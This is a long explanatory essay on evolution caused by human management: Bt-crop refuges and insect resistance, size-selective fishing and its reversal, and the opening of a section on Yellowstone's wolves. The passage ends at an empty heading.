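A little survival among one-copy larvae matters even more over several generations. In a one-gene model of this kind, with a 5% refuge, random mating and no disadvantage to being resistant, a fully recessive resistance allele takes nearly 60 generations to rise from a frequency of 0.001 to 0.1. If 5% of the one-copy larvae survive on the crop, it takes about seven. With a 20% refuge, the recessive allele takes about 250 generations, and 5% survival among one-copy larvae reduces that to about 21. For a pest with three generations a year and that 5% survival,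 the larger refuge extends the time from about two years to about seven.

Campagne and colleagues found that departures too small to detect in the field can have effects of this size. They also calculated how large a refuge was needed to keep the allele's frequency below 10% for 40 generations. Under ideal conditions, less than 5% of the crop was typically enough, but more than 40% was needed when F was 0.05, resistance was 5% of the way from recessive to dominant, and resistant insects had only modest disadvantages.

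An allele that protects an insect from Bt may also make it grow more slowly or lay fewer eggs on ordinary plants, which biologists call a fitness cost. When it does, selection in the refuge works against resistance. Resistant insects may also do worse on Bt plants than on ordinary ones. Carrière and Tabashnik compared pests that had overcome a Bt crop with pests that had not. In the first group, resistant insects survived on the crop 76% as well as on ordinary plants, compared with 43% in the second. The average fitness cost was 14% in the first group and 30% in the second. The 30% figure excludes one species, a sugarcane borer whose cost they think earlier experiments underestimated. Including it lowers the figure to 21%, and the difference between the groups could then easily be chance.

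### How many pests have become resistant

Researchers call resistance "practical" when it has evolved in the field and makes the crop noticeably less effective. They count one case for each combination of a pest species, a country and a Bt toxin. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) reports that practical resistance rose from 3 cases in 2005 to 26 in 2020. By September 2025 there were at least 31, according to *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025). *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (2026) reports at least 35, in 11 species and eight countries.

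In 2020, the crop still worked in 47 of the 73 cases listed, so the rise to 26 cases of resistance does not mean that refuges failed everywhere. In 30 of the 47, the insects were as susceptible as ever after up to 25 years of exposure. The other 17 were early warnings, in which susceptibility had declined. Farmers also planted far more Bt crops over the period, with more kinds of toxin, so there were more chances for resistance to appear. One case may cover a few counties or a whole country, and the count does not measure how much crop was lost.

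The theory predicts fairly well which pests become resistant. In one set of monitoring data for crops with a single toxin, resistance was recessive in six of the nine cases where fewer than 1% of insects were resistant, and in none of the five cases of practical resistance. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with later reviews.

Bt corn controlled the European corn borer in North America for more than two decades before researchers found resistance in Nova Scotia in 2018. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* describes further detections in Quebec and Manitoba, and resistance in Canada to two more toxins between 2019 and 2023. It recommends closer monitoring in regions that grow little Bt corn, where a company might not expect resistance.

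### Pink bollworm in three countries

The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton seeds inside the boll, has been exposed to Bt cotton in the United States, India and China, with different results in each country.

After ten years of refuges, the moths in Arizona were still susceptible to Bt cotton, even though resistance had seemed likely there. The insect feeds mainly on cotton and has five generations a year in the state, researchers had already bred resistant strains in the laboratory, and Bt varieties had covered more than half of Arizona's cotton since 1997.

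In 2006 managers began releasing sterile pink bollworm moths from aircraft and allowed growers to plant Bt cotton without refuges. The sterile moths replaced the refuges as a way to slow resistance, because a resistant moth that emerged from a Bt field would probably mate with a sterile one and leave no offspring. Managers released 11.4 billion moths in Arizona by 2014, at about 400 per hectare each week over Bt cotton and ten times as many over ordinary cotton, where more wild moths survived.

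Researchers found no pink bollworm larvae in 86,413 Arizona cotton bolls checked between 2010 and 2018, and in 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton. Insecticide use on cotton fell by 82%, and Tabashnik estimates that farmers saved $192 million from 2014 to 2019. Refuges alone would not have eradicated the pest, because they are designed to keep it alive. This indirect method kept the Bt toxin effective for ten years, and the toxin was then combined with a direct method, the release of sterile moths, to remove the pest. The sterile moths would have faced a much larger wild population if Bt cotton had already stopped working.

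India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and required refuges, and researchers first found resistant pink bollworms in Gujarat in 2009. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) explains that sellers of approved seed supplied a separate bag of refuge seed, but most growers did not plant it because they feared losing money and a second variety complicated their work. Sellers of unapproved Bt seed usually supplied no refuge seed at all. Inspecting more than seven million small farms would have been very difficult. The moth later became resistant to two-toxin cotton too, in less than ten years.

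China did not require refuges for Bt cotton, and resistance in the pink bollworm increased at first. From 2009, many growers switched to cheaper seed produced by self-pollinating Bt hybrids. Each hybrid had one copy of the Bt gene, so a quarter of its offspring inherited none. These ordinary plants, scattered through the fields, formed an accidental refuge, and resistance declined.

Farms, climates and regulators differ among the three countries, so the contrast between the United States and India could have several causes. The Chinese result is stronger evidence that refuges slow resistance, because resistance rose as refuges became scarce and fell as they became common within the same country.

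### A larger refuge against dominant resistance

Another Chinese pest, the cotton bollworm (*Helicoverpa armigera*), is a test of what refuges can do when the theory's conditions fail. It eats many crops. In northern China, it acquired a mutation that gives largely dominant resistance, so one copy is enough for many larvae to survive on Bt cotton. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, tracked the mutation for 15 years. Its frequency rose from 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016. By then it was common as well as dominant, so the researchers expected it to take over quickly, but in 2020 its frequency was still 0.10.

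The landscape had changed. Farmers in the region cut their cotton planting by 78% between 2010 and 2019, because labour was expensive, cotton prices had fallen and government policy favoured corn. The corn and other crops that replaced the cotton contained no Bt toxin. Plants without the toxin made up an average of 66% of the insect's effective habitat until 2015, and 85% from 2016.

Guan and colleagues then simulated the mutation's spread under three assumptions. If refuges had no effect, its frequency would have passed 0.75 by 2007. If only non-Bt cotton counted as a refuge, it would have passed 0.75 by 2009. With all the non-Bt crops included, the model predicted a frequency of 0.13 in 2020, close to the observed 0.10. They also checked whether changes in spraying could explain the halt, but spraying had changed in the opposite direction from what would explain it.

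A refuge of 85% is far larger than any regulator would require of a farmer. Other researchers found that the change brought more bollworms, damage and spraying to the crops that replaced cotton. The balance could also end if farmers in northern China adopt Bt corn widely, because that would remove much of the refuge that now protects Bt cotton.

### Two or more toxins in one plant

Most companies now sell "pyramids", plants with two or more toxins against the same pest. Suppose recessive resistance to each of two unrelated toxins occurs in one insect in a million. Only one in a trillion would then resist both. But if the pest already resists the first toxin, only the second still works, and one insect in a million would resist both.

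Australia handled this change differently from the United States. It grew cotton with one toxin from 1996 to 2003 and required growers to keep 70% of their cotton free of it. In 2004, while Australia's bollworms were still susceptible to the first toxin, the whole industry switched to cotton with two toxins, and in 2016 it began moving to three. Tabashnik reported no practical resistance to any of these toxins.

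US cotton growers began with a minimum refuge of 4%. By 2002, some populations of a related bollworm, *Helicoverpa zea*, resisted the first toxin. Cotton with two toxins arrived the next year, but growers also kept planting single-toxin cotton until 2010, which gave the insect a chance to adapt to one toxin at a time. It now widely resists both. The third toxin, Vip3Aa, still works in most US fields, although there are early warnings of resistance, and researchers have reported practical resistance in Brazil.

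The difference in refuge size probably matters, but the two regions also differ in other ways. Cotton is the only Bt crop in Australia, so bollworms can breed on other crops without meeting Bt toxins. In the American South, bollworms move from Bt corn to Bt cotton within a season and meet similar toxins in both. Australian growers must also plant within set dates and cultivate their fields to kill pupae in the soil.

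### Corn rootworm

The western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots. Bt corn that targets it went on sale in 2003, and field studies have reported resistance since 2009. None of the toxins sold against rootworms has met the 99.9% standard for a high dose, so larvae with a single resistance allele had a reasonable chance of surviving. Regulators nevertheless set refuges at the same sizes as for pests that did receive a high dose, 20% for corn with one toxin and 5% for pyramids. The rootworm's situation is much closer to the second line of the worked example than to the first.

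Farmers in much of Iowa, Illinois and Nebraska made this worse by growing corn in the same field year after year, often with the same toxin. Rootworm larvae can't live on soybean roots, so planting soybeans every other year removes most of them. Carrière and colleagues note that demand for corn ethanol had raised corn prices and discouraged rotation.

Refuges cost farmers some money by lowering yields, and farmers or governments could spend the same amount on developing new methods. Conserving a toxin may be worthwhile even if companies can keep replacing it, because new methods may arrive late or depend on the old ones. The newest rootworm corn combines the older Bt toxins with RNA interference, which switches off a gene the insect needs. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* combined data from 12 field studies between 2005 and 2023. Where rootworms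 already resisted the Bt toxins, the new corn had more root damage and produced more beetles, even though Bt resistance does not seem to protect the insects from RNA interference. RNA interference is also better at reducing the number of beetles than at protecting the roots, and root damage is what lowers yield. Northern and western corn rootworms already cost US farmers about $2 billion a year in lost yield.

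### The current US rules

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires refuges as a condition of letting companies sell Bt seed. Its *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* lists the required refuge sizes as a share of the crop. The sizes are larger in cotton-growing regions because the bollworm feeds on both Bt corn and Bt cotton there.

| Bt corn | Refuge in the Corn Belt | Refuge in cotton regions | Non-Bt share in blended seed |
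|---|---|---|---|
| One toxin against caterpillars | 20% | 50% | not allowed |
| Several toxins against caterpillars | 5% | 20% | 5%, plus a separate refuge in cotton regions |
| One toxin against rootworms | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Several toxins against rootworms | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A refuge for caterpillar pests must be within half a mile of the Bt field. A refuge for rootworms must be inside the field or next to it, since the beetles often mate near where they emerge.

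Cotton growers in the Southeast don't need to plant a refuge, because the weeds and other crops that the pests eat count as one under EPA's rules. Western growers don't need one either, because of the pink bollworm eradication programme. Elsewhere, growers must plant 5% of their cotton without Bt if they don't spray it, or 20% if they do, because spraying kills some of the susceptible insects the refuge is meant to produce.

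Blended seed has the non-Bt seeds mixed into the bag, so a farmer who plants it cannot skip the refuge. AgWeb's *Refuge on the Rise* reports that the share of growers planting only blends rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014. The disadvantage of blends is that larvae can crawl between plants. A caterpillar with one resistance allele may survive if it starts on a non-Bt plant and moves to a Bt plant when it is larger, and a susceptible caterpillar may die after moving from a non-Bt plant to a Bt one.

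For rootworms, EPA has added measures that do not depend on refuges. Its *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance*, updated in June 2026, requires companies to promote crop rotation and investigate unexpected damage. If tests confirm resistance, affected farms within half a mile must switch to other controls, such as planting soybeans or using a different toxin.

DTN Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020) describes EPA's proposal that year to go further by phasing out corn and cotton in which only one toxin still worked and raising the refuge in blended seed from 5% to 10%. Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits* quotes an Illinois farmer who thought the larger blend would only reduce growers' income, and the National Cotton Council questioned EPA's authority to penalise southern corn growers. EPA's current table still lists a 5% refuge for blended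 seed.

### Why farmers skip refuges

A farmer who plants a refuge accepts any extra insect damage this year. The benefit comes later and goes to every farmer whose fields the insects can reach. A farmer who skips the refuge still gets nearly all the benefit if the neighbours plant theirs. Economists call this a commons problem. As in overfishing, people use up a shared resource, which here is the insects' susceptibility.

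Compliance with refuge requirements in the United States declined as Bt corn spread. No-Till Farmer's *Concerns About Refuge Acres* reports that compliance was often above 90% between 2003 and 2005. In 2008, 78% of growers using Bt corn against corn borers planted a large enough refuge, as did 74% of those using it against rootworms. More than a third of the rootworm group planted the refuge too far away.

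Enforcement is weak, partly because EPA regulates the seed companies, which then have to check and punish customers they want to keep. The companies survey growers anonymously and visit some farms. A first violation leads to a warning letter, more instruction and another visit the following year. A grower who fails again can lose access to that company's Bt seed for a season, but can buy similar seed from a competitor.

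A refuge may cost farmers less than they think. NC State Extension's *Bt Corn and Refuge* reports that trials in 2022 and 2023 found no difference in yield between Bt and non-Bt corn from the same companies, although another study found a small advantage for Bt when farmers planted late. These trials were in North Carolina, and the result might not hold in an Iowa field full of rootworms. In research described by NC State University (2017), growers said that rebates on non-Bt seed would do more to persuade them to plant refuges than stricter enforcement or pressure from neighbours.

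### Why farmers buy too much Bt seed

Refuge rules set a minimum for ordinary corn but let farmers plant Bt corn on the rest whether or not they need it. Ziwei Ye, Christian Krupke and colleagues examined the need for protection against rootworms using 12 years of field trials from ten states. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) summarises their results. Between 2014 and 2016 rootworms caused estimated losses of 47.5 bushels an acre in the western Corn Belt but only 8.5 in the east, where farmers rotate their crops more. Farmers in both areas still planted rootworm-resistant corn at similar rates.

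Planting the rootworm trait can be a mistake in two separate ways. Suppose the trait adds $15 an acre to the price of seed. In a western field it prevents $60 of damage per acre, so buying it is in the farmer's own interest, even though it speeds up resistance for everyone. In an eastern field it prevents only $5 of damage per acre, so the farmer loses $10 an acre and also speeds up resistance. The western farmer needs an incentive to act differently, but the eastern farmer only needs better information and access to suitable seed without the trait.

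Ye and colleagues found much of the second kind, especially in the east. Beckwith, in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, reports their estimate that growers there lost a total of $1.6 billion over the technology's lifetime. Farmers often knew little about how many rootworms they had. Companies also bundle traits, so a farmer who wants the best-yielding hybrid may have to take the rootworm toxin with it. Christina DiFonzo, an entomologist at Michigan State University, compared this to cable television packages full of channels nobody asked for.

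DiFonzo also called the loss of susceptibility irreversible. That may prove true for rootworms, but China's pink bollworms became more susceptible again once refuges returned. Whether susceptibility can recover depends on how much resistance harms the insect and how much land farmers are willing to plant with crops that lack the toxin.

### Whether the growers are at fault

Dominic Reisig, an entomologist at North Carolina State University, and Katherine Dentzman of Iowa State University argued in April 2026 that officials blame growers for a problem that the whole seed system creates. They point to a shortage of high-yielding seed without Bt, weak enforcement and seed companies with little reason to promote refuge corn, according to NC State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn*. The participants make individually sensible decisions that together fail to keep the toxin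 effective.

The comparison between countries mostly supports them. In Australia a growers' association helps run the refuge programme, growers sign contracts that require refuges, and the company audits them. Carrière and colleagues consider the programme very successful. Australian growers had also already faced a crisis when bollworms became resistant to their insecticides, so they knew the consequences of failure. In Brazil, where refuges were voluntary, as few as 20% of growers may have followed the recommendations. Having one seed supplier, as Australia did, is not enough by itself. South Africa also had only one when it introduced Bt corn, but few farmers planted refuges and a stem-boring moth soon became resistant.

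Still, growers make the final choice, and results from the eastern Corn Belt suggest that some would earn more by choosing different seed. Better information could help them even without changes to the seed market. It would do less in the western Corn Belt, where the toxin is worth buying and the damage from overuse falls mainly on other people.

The EPA has proposed making growers buy refuge seed when they buy Bt seed. Reisig and Dentzman consider this an improvement because it moves the decision to the point of sale, where a dealer can record it. But a grower who has paid for the seed can still leave it in the bag, as many Indian cotton growers did. Reisig and Dentzman suggest tracking seed sales, publishing how well non-Bt hybrids yield, and concentrating on a few good hybrids that companies can sell with or without particular traits. New hybrids take about five years to reach the market,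 so companies would have to start breeding them well before any new requirement took effect.

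## Fishing rules that changed the fish

Officials wrote the refuge rules for engineered crops with selection in mind, but fisheries agencies set minimum size limits to let young fish grow and breed before boats may take them. Because the limits direct fishing at larger fish, they can also favour fish that grow slowly or mature at a small size. Biologists call the resulting inherited changes fisheries-induced evolution. *'Undesirable' evolution can be reversed in fish, scientists show* (2009), a university press release, notes that most fisheries rely on minimum limits and very few have maximum ones.

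Fishing is the main cause of death in many fish stocks, and Jørgensen et al. (2007) report that fishing mortality may exceed natural mortality by more than 400%.

### How a size limit selects

Suppose boats may keep only fish of 40 cm or more, they catch half of the legal fish each year, and fish die from no other cause. A fish that first breeds at 35 cm leaves offspring before any boat may keep it. A fish that grows 10 cm a year and first breeds at 60 cm must survive two fishing seasons before it breeds, and only one in four does. Large fish lay many more eggs, so maturing late can be an advantage in an unfished stock. Here, the late breeder's first clutch would have to be four times as large to match the early breeder's on average, even without counting any later clutches the early breeder has.

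Slow growth can be an advantage for a similar reason. A fish that takes five years to reach 40 cm stays safe two years longer than one that takes three.

Fishing can cause fish to evolve even without a size limit. Jørgensen and colleagues note that, in theory, higher mortality of almost any kind favours fish that mature earlier and at a smaller size, because a fish that waits may die before it breeds. Taking mainly large fish adds to that pressure.

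### The silverside experiment

David Conover and Stephan Munch of Stony Brook University, in New York, tested the idea on the Atlantic silverside, a small coastal fish with one generation a year. Salinas, Perez and colleagues (2012) describe the design in *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection*. The experiment began in 1998 with six captive populations founded from wild fish. When the fish were 190 days old, the researchers measured them, removed 90% and bred the next generation from the rest. They removed the largest fish from two populations, the smallest from two, and randomly chosen fish from the other two. The Mail & Guardian reports that they removed 900 fish per group.

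All six populations had the same food and laboratory conditions, so lasting differences between the three regimes had to be inherited. Stony Brook University's *A fish eye view of management through an evolutionary lens* (2002) reports that average size fell dramatically within four generations where the researchers took the largest fish, and rose where they took the smallest. Zimmer (2003) writes that the fish whose largest members were taken had evolved to grow only half as large. The randomly harvested fish did not change in size.

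In the first year, taking the largest fish produced the heaviest catch and taking the smallest produced the lightest. After that the order reversed, and the populations that lost their smallest fish yielded more in each generation. An agency that chose among the three regimes by their first catch would therefore have picked the one with the lowest catches later. The survivors in the populations that lost their smallest fish also had twice the reproductive output of those in the populations that lost their largest.

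By the fifth generation, the females, now smaller, were laying such small eggs that few larvae survived. Conover said the team struggled to produce enough fish for a sixth generation, and that continued culling would eventually have driven the population extinct (Tibbetts 2009, *Reversing Human Impacts on Fish Evolution*).

Few fisheries remove 90% of the fish with an exact size cut-off. Hobday, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Darwinian fisheries science needs to consider realistic fishing pressures*, argue that forecasts for real stocks should use the pressures those stocks face. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* compares rates of change. In the silversides, weight at 190 days fell by 17% a year. The fastest change in its sample of wild stocks was 3.5 to 4% a year, in the age at which Atlantic cod mature. The fastest in computer models was 1.4 to 1.9% a year, with fishing that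 removed roughly 70 to 80% of the fish annually.

Much of the gap between the rates of change in silversides and wild cod comes from measuring per year rather than per generation. For a fish with a five-year generation, 4% a year is about 18% a generation, close to the silverside figure. But the comparison is loose, because weight and age at maturity are different traits and growing conditions may explain part of the change in the wild.

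Other experiments mostly found changes in the same direction, but the size of the change varied. In a decade-long guppy experiment, *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality* found that fish from lines that lost their largest members were about 8% shorter at maturity than fish from randomly harvested lines. Earlier experiments had found differences of 1 to 22%. In two of them, the lines that lost their large fish did not evolve, and the difference arose because the lines that lost their small fish grew larger. The same happened with medaka, a small Japanese fish, in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size*.

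### What recovered when the culling stopped

From the sixth generation to the tenth, the researchers harvested all the silverside populations at random. In the populations whose fish had become smaller, size began to increase again, although the breeder's equation predicts no change once selection stops. Some selection had continued because females with larger clutches contributed more larvae to the next generation, and this favoured large fish once the harvest no longer targeted them.

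The recovery was slow and still incomplete after five generations. Conover's team estimated that a full recovery would take about 12 generations, more than twice as long as the shrinking had taken. Cod have a generation time of about five years, so 12 generations would take about 60 years. Tibbetts gives a range of 30 to 80 years for harvested species in general, with generation times of three to seven years.

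These figures extend a five-generation trend well beyond the data, and wild fish could recover faster or slower. Still, they are more encouraging than earlier expectations. In 2003 Conover thought that fisheries would suffer low yields for a long time, because natural selection for large size is far milder than selection by fishing. Enberg et al. (2009) note theoretical reasons why such changes might be impossible to reverse within any practical period.

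A longer experiment subjected zebrafish to five generations of size-selective harvest, after which the line that had shrunk was on average 4.9 mm shorter than the randomly harvested fish. *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations* reports that the gap was 1.5 mm, or 6.4%, ten generations after the selective harvest ended. The fish had regained most, but not all, of their lost length in twice the time it took to lose it.

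Traits other than size also changed. Salinas and colleagues examined the silversides again in the eleventh generation. Larval survival no longer differed detectably between the three regimes, and the difference in length at hatching between the two size-selected groups had fallen from 6.8% to 3.2%. But eggs from the populations that had lost their small fish were still 13% larger than eggs from those that had lost their large ones, and the two groups still differed in how much they ate and how many vertebrae they had. A stock that returns to its old average length may therefore still differ from the original in ways that affect its growth and survival.

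Adapting to fishing can also have advantages while the fishing continues. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations*, an earlier study of zebrafish, fed the changes it measured into a population model. In the model, the evolved fish multiplied faster than the original ones under harvest but recovered more slowly once the fishery closed.

### Telling inherited change from plastic change

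Wild fish may mature at a smaller size because their genes have changed, or because poor food, warm water or low oxygen has altered how they grow. Biologists call the second kind plastic change. The distinction matters to managers because plastic change can disappear within a generation once conditions improve, while inherited change may last for decades.

The cleanest way to test whether differences between populations are inherited is to raise animals from each in identical conditions, as researchers did with silversides and young cane toads. But this is hard to do with cod, which take years to mature, and researchers can't raise cod from 1950 alongside today's.

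Researchers with good records can instead estimate a probabilistic maturation reaction norm, the chance that a fish of a given age and size will mature. Suppose that in 1980 a three-year-old cod 40 cm long had a 30% chance of maturing that year. If food then becomes scarce, fewer three-year-olds reach 40 cm and the stock matures later, but those that do reach 40 cm still have a 30% chance. If the chance for cod of that age and size rises to 60%, a change in growth cannot explain the rise. The cause may be genetic, though temperature or diet can also affect maturation directly.

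The third approach is to compare DNA from old and recent samples, which works best when one gene has a large effect. *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod* (Han, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) calls Atlantic salmon the most compelling case. Over 40 years, the salmon's age at maturity fell as the frequency of one gene variant changed. That gene explains 39% of the variation in age at maturity, and the change was correlated with fishing pressure. Growth in most fish, however, depends on hundreds of genes with tiny effects, so selection can change it substantially while the frequency of each variant barely changes.

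### The shrinking cod of the eastern Baltic

The eastern Baltic cod fishery landed 400,000 tonnes a year at its peak in the mid-1980s. Fishing mortality was typically two to three times the level that would have given the largest sustainable catch. The stock declined sharply, and in 2019 governments banned targeted fishing for it.

Han and colleagues studied the growth of 154 of these cod, caught between 1996 and 2019. The growth rings in a Baltic cod's ear bones are too unclear to give a reliable age, so the researchers estimated age from seasonal changes in the bones' chemistry. They also estimated each fish's asymptotic length, the length it would approach if it lived indefinitely. The median fell by 48% over the period. The estimated asymptotic body length was 115 cm for the 1996 fish and 54 cm for the 2019 fish. These lengths are extrapolations, because the oldest fish in the study was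 seven years old.

To look for inherited change, the researchers chose the 336 genetic variants most closely associated with growth. The frequencies of these variants had shifted in a consistent direction over time, far more than those of random sets of 336. The growth-associated variants also tended to lie in the parts of the genome that differed most between 1996 and 2019. However, no single variant was significant after correction for the number tested, and the genome as a whole showed no sign of selection. Also, because growth fell over the period, a variant that became rarer by chance could be mistaken for one that speeds growth unless the analysis fully allowed for the year of capture.

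Han and colleagues argue that the environment alone is an unlikely explanation. They calculate that warming over the period should have reduced body size by only about 6%. Low oxygen should slow growth at every age, but the cod grew as much in their first year in 2019 as in 1996. The oxygen argument is weaker, since older cod feed differently and may live in different water. The researchers say their study cannot establish a definitive link to fishing.

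In the same stock, the length at which half the cod are mature has halved since the 1990s, from about 40 cm to about 20 cm. Svedäng, Hornborg and Grimvall (2024), in *Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod (Gadus morhua)*, favour a different explanation for this change. Using Swedish survey records going back to 1919, they found that size at maturity had already declined in the 1930s, then stayed at around 40 cm until the 1990s, including during the years of record catches. Over the century, it rose and fell with the size of the largest fish in the surveys, which they treat as a measure of the stock's potential for growth.

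They also point out that trawls mostly catch cod from about 35 cm, so a fish that matures at 20 cm does so long before it enters the fishery. Fishing could still select for early maturity, because a fish that risks capture at 35 cm gains by breeding earlier. Heavy fishing also removes large fish, so the size of the largest fish is not an independent measure of growing conditions.

The timing is harder to explain by fishing. Fishing mortality fell to almost nothing over the decade before the study, yet size at maturity kept falling. An evolved change might last for decades after fishing is reduced, but it should not keep progressing. Something else must be causing the continued decline, even if earlier fishing also altered the genes for growth. Han and colleagues studied growth and Svedäng and colleagues studied maturity, so their accounts are compatible. Only about 20% of the variation in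 cod's size at maturity is heritable, so the environment could have a large effect.

### Evidence from other wild stocks

Cod off Newfoundland and northern Norway also began maturing younger during the twentieth century. In *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod* (2021), Pinsky, Eikeset and colleagues compared 346,290 points in the genomes of fish from before and after intensive fishing. They found no substantial loss of genetic diversity and no sign that any variant had spread rapidly under strong selection, but they could not exclude small changes in many genes at once.

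Two years later, Reid, Star and Pinsky tested the same data for that in *Detecting parallel polygenic adaptation to novel evolutionary pressure in wild populations* (2023). If both populations had adapted to a similar pressure, the same variants should have become more common on both sides of the Atlantic. They found a weak correlation, about 0.08, between the changes in the two populations, but simulations without selection gave values near zero with realistic levels of migration. The 2021 result is therefore better evidence against rapid change in a few important genes than against evolution in general. The 2023 result does not identify fishing as the cause, because both populations also experienced changes in climate and in the species around them.

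*Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* (Hooft van Huysduynen, Campuzano Jiménez and colleagues, June 2026) found a much stronger genetic signal in Lake Malombe, a tropical lake in Malawi. In the 1980s fishers there adopted a net that takes fish of all sizes. Annual catches fell from about 10,000 tonnes in 1990 to less than 1,000 in the early 2000s. One of the remaining species, the small cichlid *Copadichromis mloto*, now matures at a much smaller size. Males in Lake Malombe breed in their first year, compared with their third in neighbouring Lake Malawi, where fishing is lighter. The study compared the genomes of almost 200 fish and identified 473 regions that appear to have been under recent selection in Lake Malombe.

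Several of the strongest signals lie near genes involved in growth or the timing of reproduction. With 1,155 genes in or near the selected regions, some would probably have looked relevant by chance. The study's main limitation is that it compares two lakes instead of one lake over time. Lake Malombe is shallower, murkier and more productive than Lake Malawi, and its basin may have been dry 200 years ago, so fishing is not the only pressure its fish have had to adapt to. Fishing remains a good explanation for the earlier breeding, which appeared as fishing intensified. Cichlids breed readily in captivity, so researchers could raise fish from both lakes in the same tanks and measure how much of the difference is inherited.

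If fishing is the cause, the case also shows that removing a size limit would not by itself stop selection for early breeding. The Malombe nets catch both small and large fish, and the high death rate alone favours it.

### Slots, reserves and lighter fishing

Conover's preferred remedy is a harvest slot, which lets people keep only medium-sized fish. In the earlier example, suppose fish become protected again at 60 cm. A fish that grows 10 cm a year spends two seasons in the slot and has a one in four chance of surviving them. One that grows 20 cm a year spends one season there and has a one in two chance. Fish that survive the slot are then protected for the rest of their lives, when they produce the most eggs. The slot therefore favors fast growth, whereas a minimum limit alone leaves fish at risk however large they become.

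Models support harvest slots, but the benefits vary. *Eco‐evolutionary responses to recreational fishing under different harvest regulations* cites models of pike in which slots changed the selection on growth and size at maturity and increased the weight of the catch. In another model, which covered several kinds of fish, slots increased the number of fish caught and left more old fish in the water, but reduced the total weight of the catch and the size of the fish kept. In the study's own model of trout, a maximum length limit helped less than expected, possibly because even the strictest limits protected only 20 to 30% of the largest trout. The model also left out the advantage that large mothers can give their young through larger eggs, so it may understate the benefit.

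Maine's lobster fishery already has a slot, which suggests that such a rule is practical. A slot works only if the animals survive being caught and returned, so it suits traps and rods better than a trawl that crushes much of its catch.

Conover also proposed marine reserves closed to all fishing, which could preserve natural genetic variation. Palkovacs's *Bringing the Big Fish Back* compares the problem with insecticide resistance, and a reserve resembles a Bt refuge. Fishing does not select against large fish inside the reserve, and if they or their young move out, they breed with fish from the harvested area. As with refuges, the effect depends on size and mixing. A small reserve does little for fish that regularly leave it, and a reserve with no movement in or out cannot influence the fished stock.

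Reducing the total catch is the simplest remedy, and the case for it depends least on the genetic debate. It weakens selection for early breeding whether or not the gear favours large fish, and it lets numbers rebuild even if the fish have shrunk for other reasons. In a University of Oslo press release, Pinsky says that reducing fishing and addressing other environmental changes, including climate change, will be important for recovery. But the Baltic cod have not returned to good condition since the 2019 ban, so ending fishing may not be enough for a stock to recover.

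Some wild stocks have changed in the hoped-for direction after fishing eased. Pike growth in Lake Windermere, England, appears to have rebounded. Feiner, Chong and colleagues (2015), in *Rapidly shifting maturation schedules following reduced commercial harvest in a freshwater fish*, report a quick response in maturity as well. *Reaction norm analysis reveals rapid shifts toward delayed maturation* found that yellow perch in Lake Erie, which people still fish, had shifted towards maturing later. Reaction norm analysis accounts for changes in growth, so this is better evidence of evolution than a rise in size at maturity alone. But Svedäng and colleagues cite other work in which several Lake Erie species changed their size at maturity at the same time, regardless of how heavily people fished them, which points to a shared environmental cause.

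There appears to be no documented case of fishery managers trying to change inherited growth or maturity and then measuring whether they had succeeded. In 2009 Conover said that the idea was still controversial among scientists and might take years to enter management plans. In 2025 Han and colleagues were still recommending that managers set a fishing limit that accounts for evolution. A proper trial would need similar stocks under different rules, and DNA samples from before the rules changed. A trial with cod would probably still be running when the people who started it had retired.

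## Wolves returned to Yellowstone

In 1995 and 1996 US federal agencies released wolves in Yellowstone National Park, about seventy years after a government campaign had wiped them out there. Elk then declined, and in many places willows and aspens that elk had kept short for decades began to grow. Ecologists who work in the park largely agree that some recovery has passed down the food chain, but they dispute its size and how much of it to credit to wolves. Textbooks and newspapers often go further and present the case as proof that restoring one predator can repair a landscape. The case is included here because wolves affected the numbers and behaviour of other species, not their inherited traits.

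### Culling elk before the wolves came back

The dispute centres on the northern range, about 100,000 hectares of valleys and hills where the park's largest elk herd has traditionally spent the winter. With wolves gone, cougars nearly gone and hunting banned inside the park, elk became numerous. By the 1930s concern about overgrazing was growing, and the park culled elk until 1968. According to Painter, Beschta and Ripple (2025), in *Changing aspen stand structure following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, the cull did not rescue the aspens because about 80% of the herd still wintered inside the park, enough to keep the young trees short. After the culling ended, the herd grew to record size, and winter starvation became its main limit.

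The culls of the 1950s and 1960s also came late for the willows. By then, the change from willow thickets to grassland was already well under way, according to *Bite‐DNA Shows Substantial Browsing on Willows (Salix spp.) by North American Bison* (Jansson, Spitzer and colleagues, 2026). Beavers, which eat willow and build with it, had disappeared from this part of the park by the 1940s.

The legal purpose of the wolf releases was to restore an endangered species to part of its former range. Many ecologists also hoped that wolves would do what culling had not.

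### From wolves to streams

A trophic cascade is an effect that passes down a food chain. In Yellowstone it would begin with wolves killing elk and perhaps scaring the survivors away from places where wolves hunt easily. Elk would eat fewer shoots, and willows and aspens would grow out of their reach. Taller willows would give beavers food and building material. Beaver dams would flood the valley floor and raise the water table, which would help more willows grow.

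The loss of the wolves had caused the same series of changes in reverse. After the beavers left, small streams cut deeper into the ground, and the water table sank below the willows' roots.

### The case for a strong cascade

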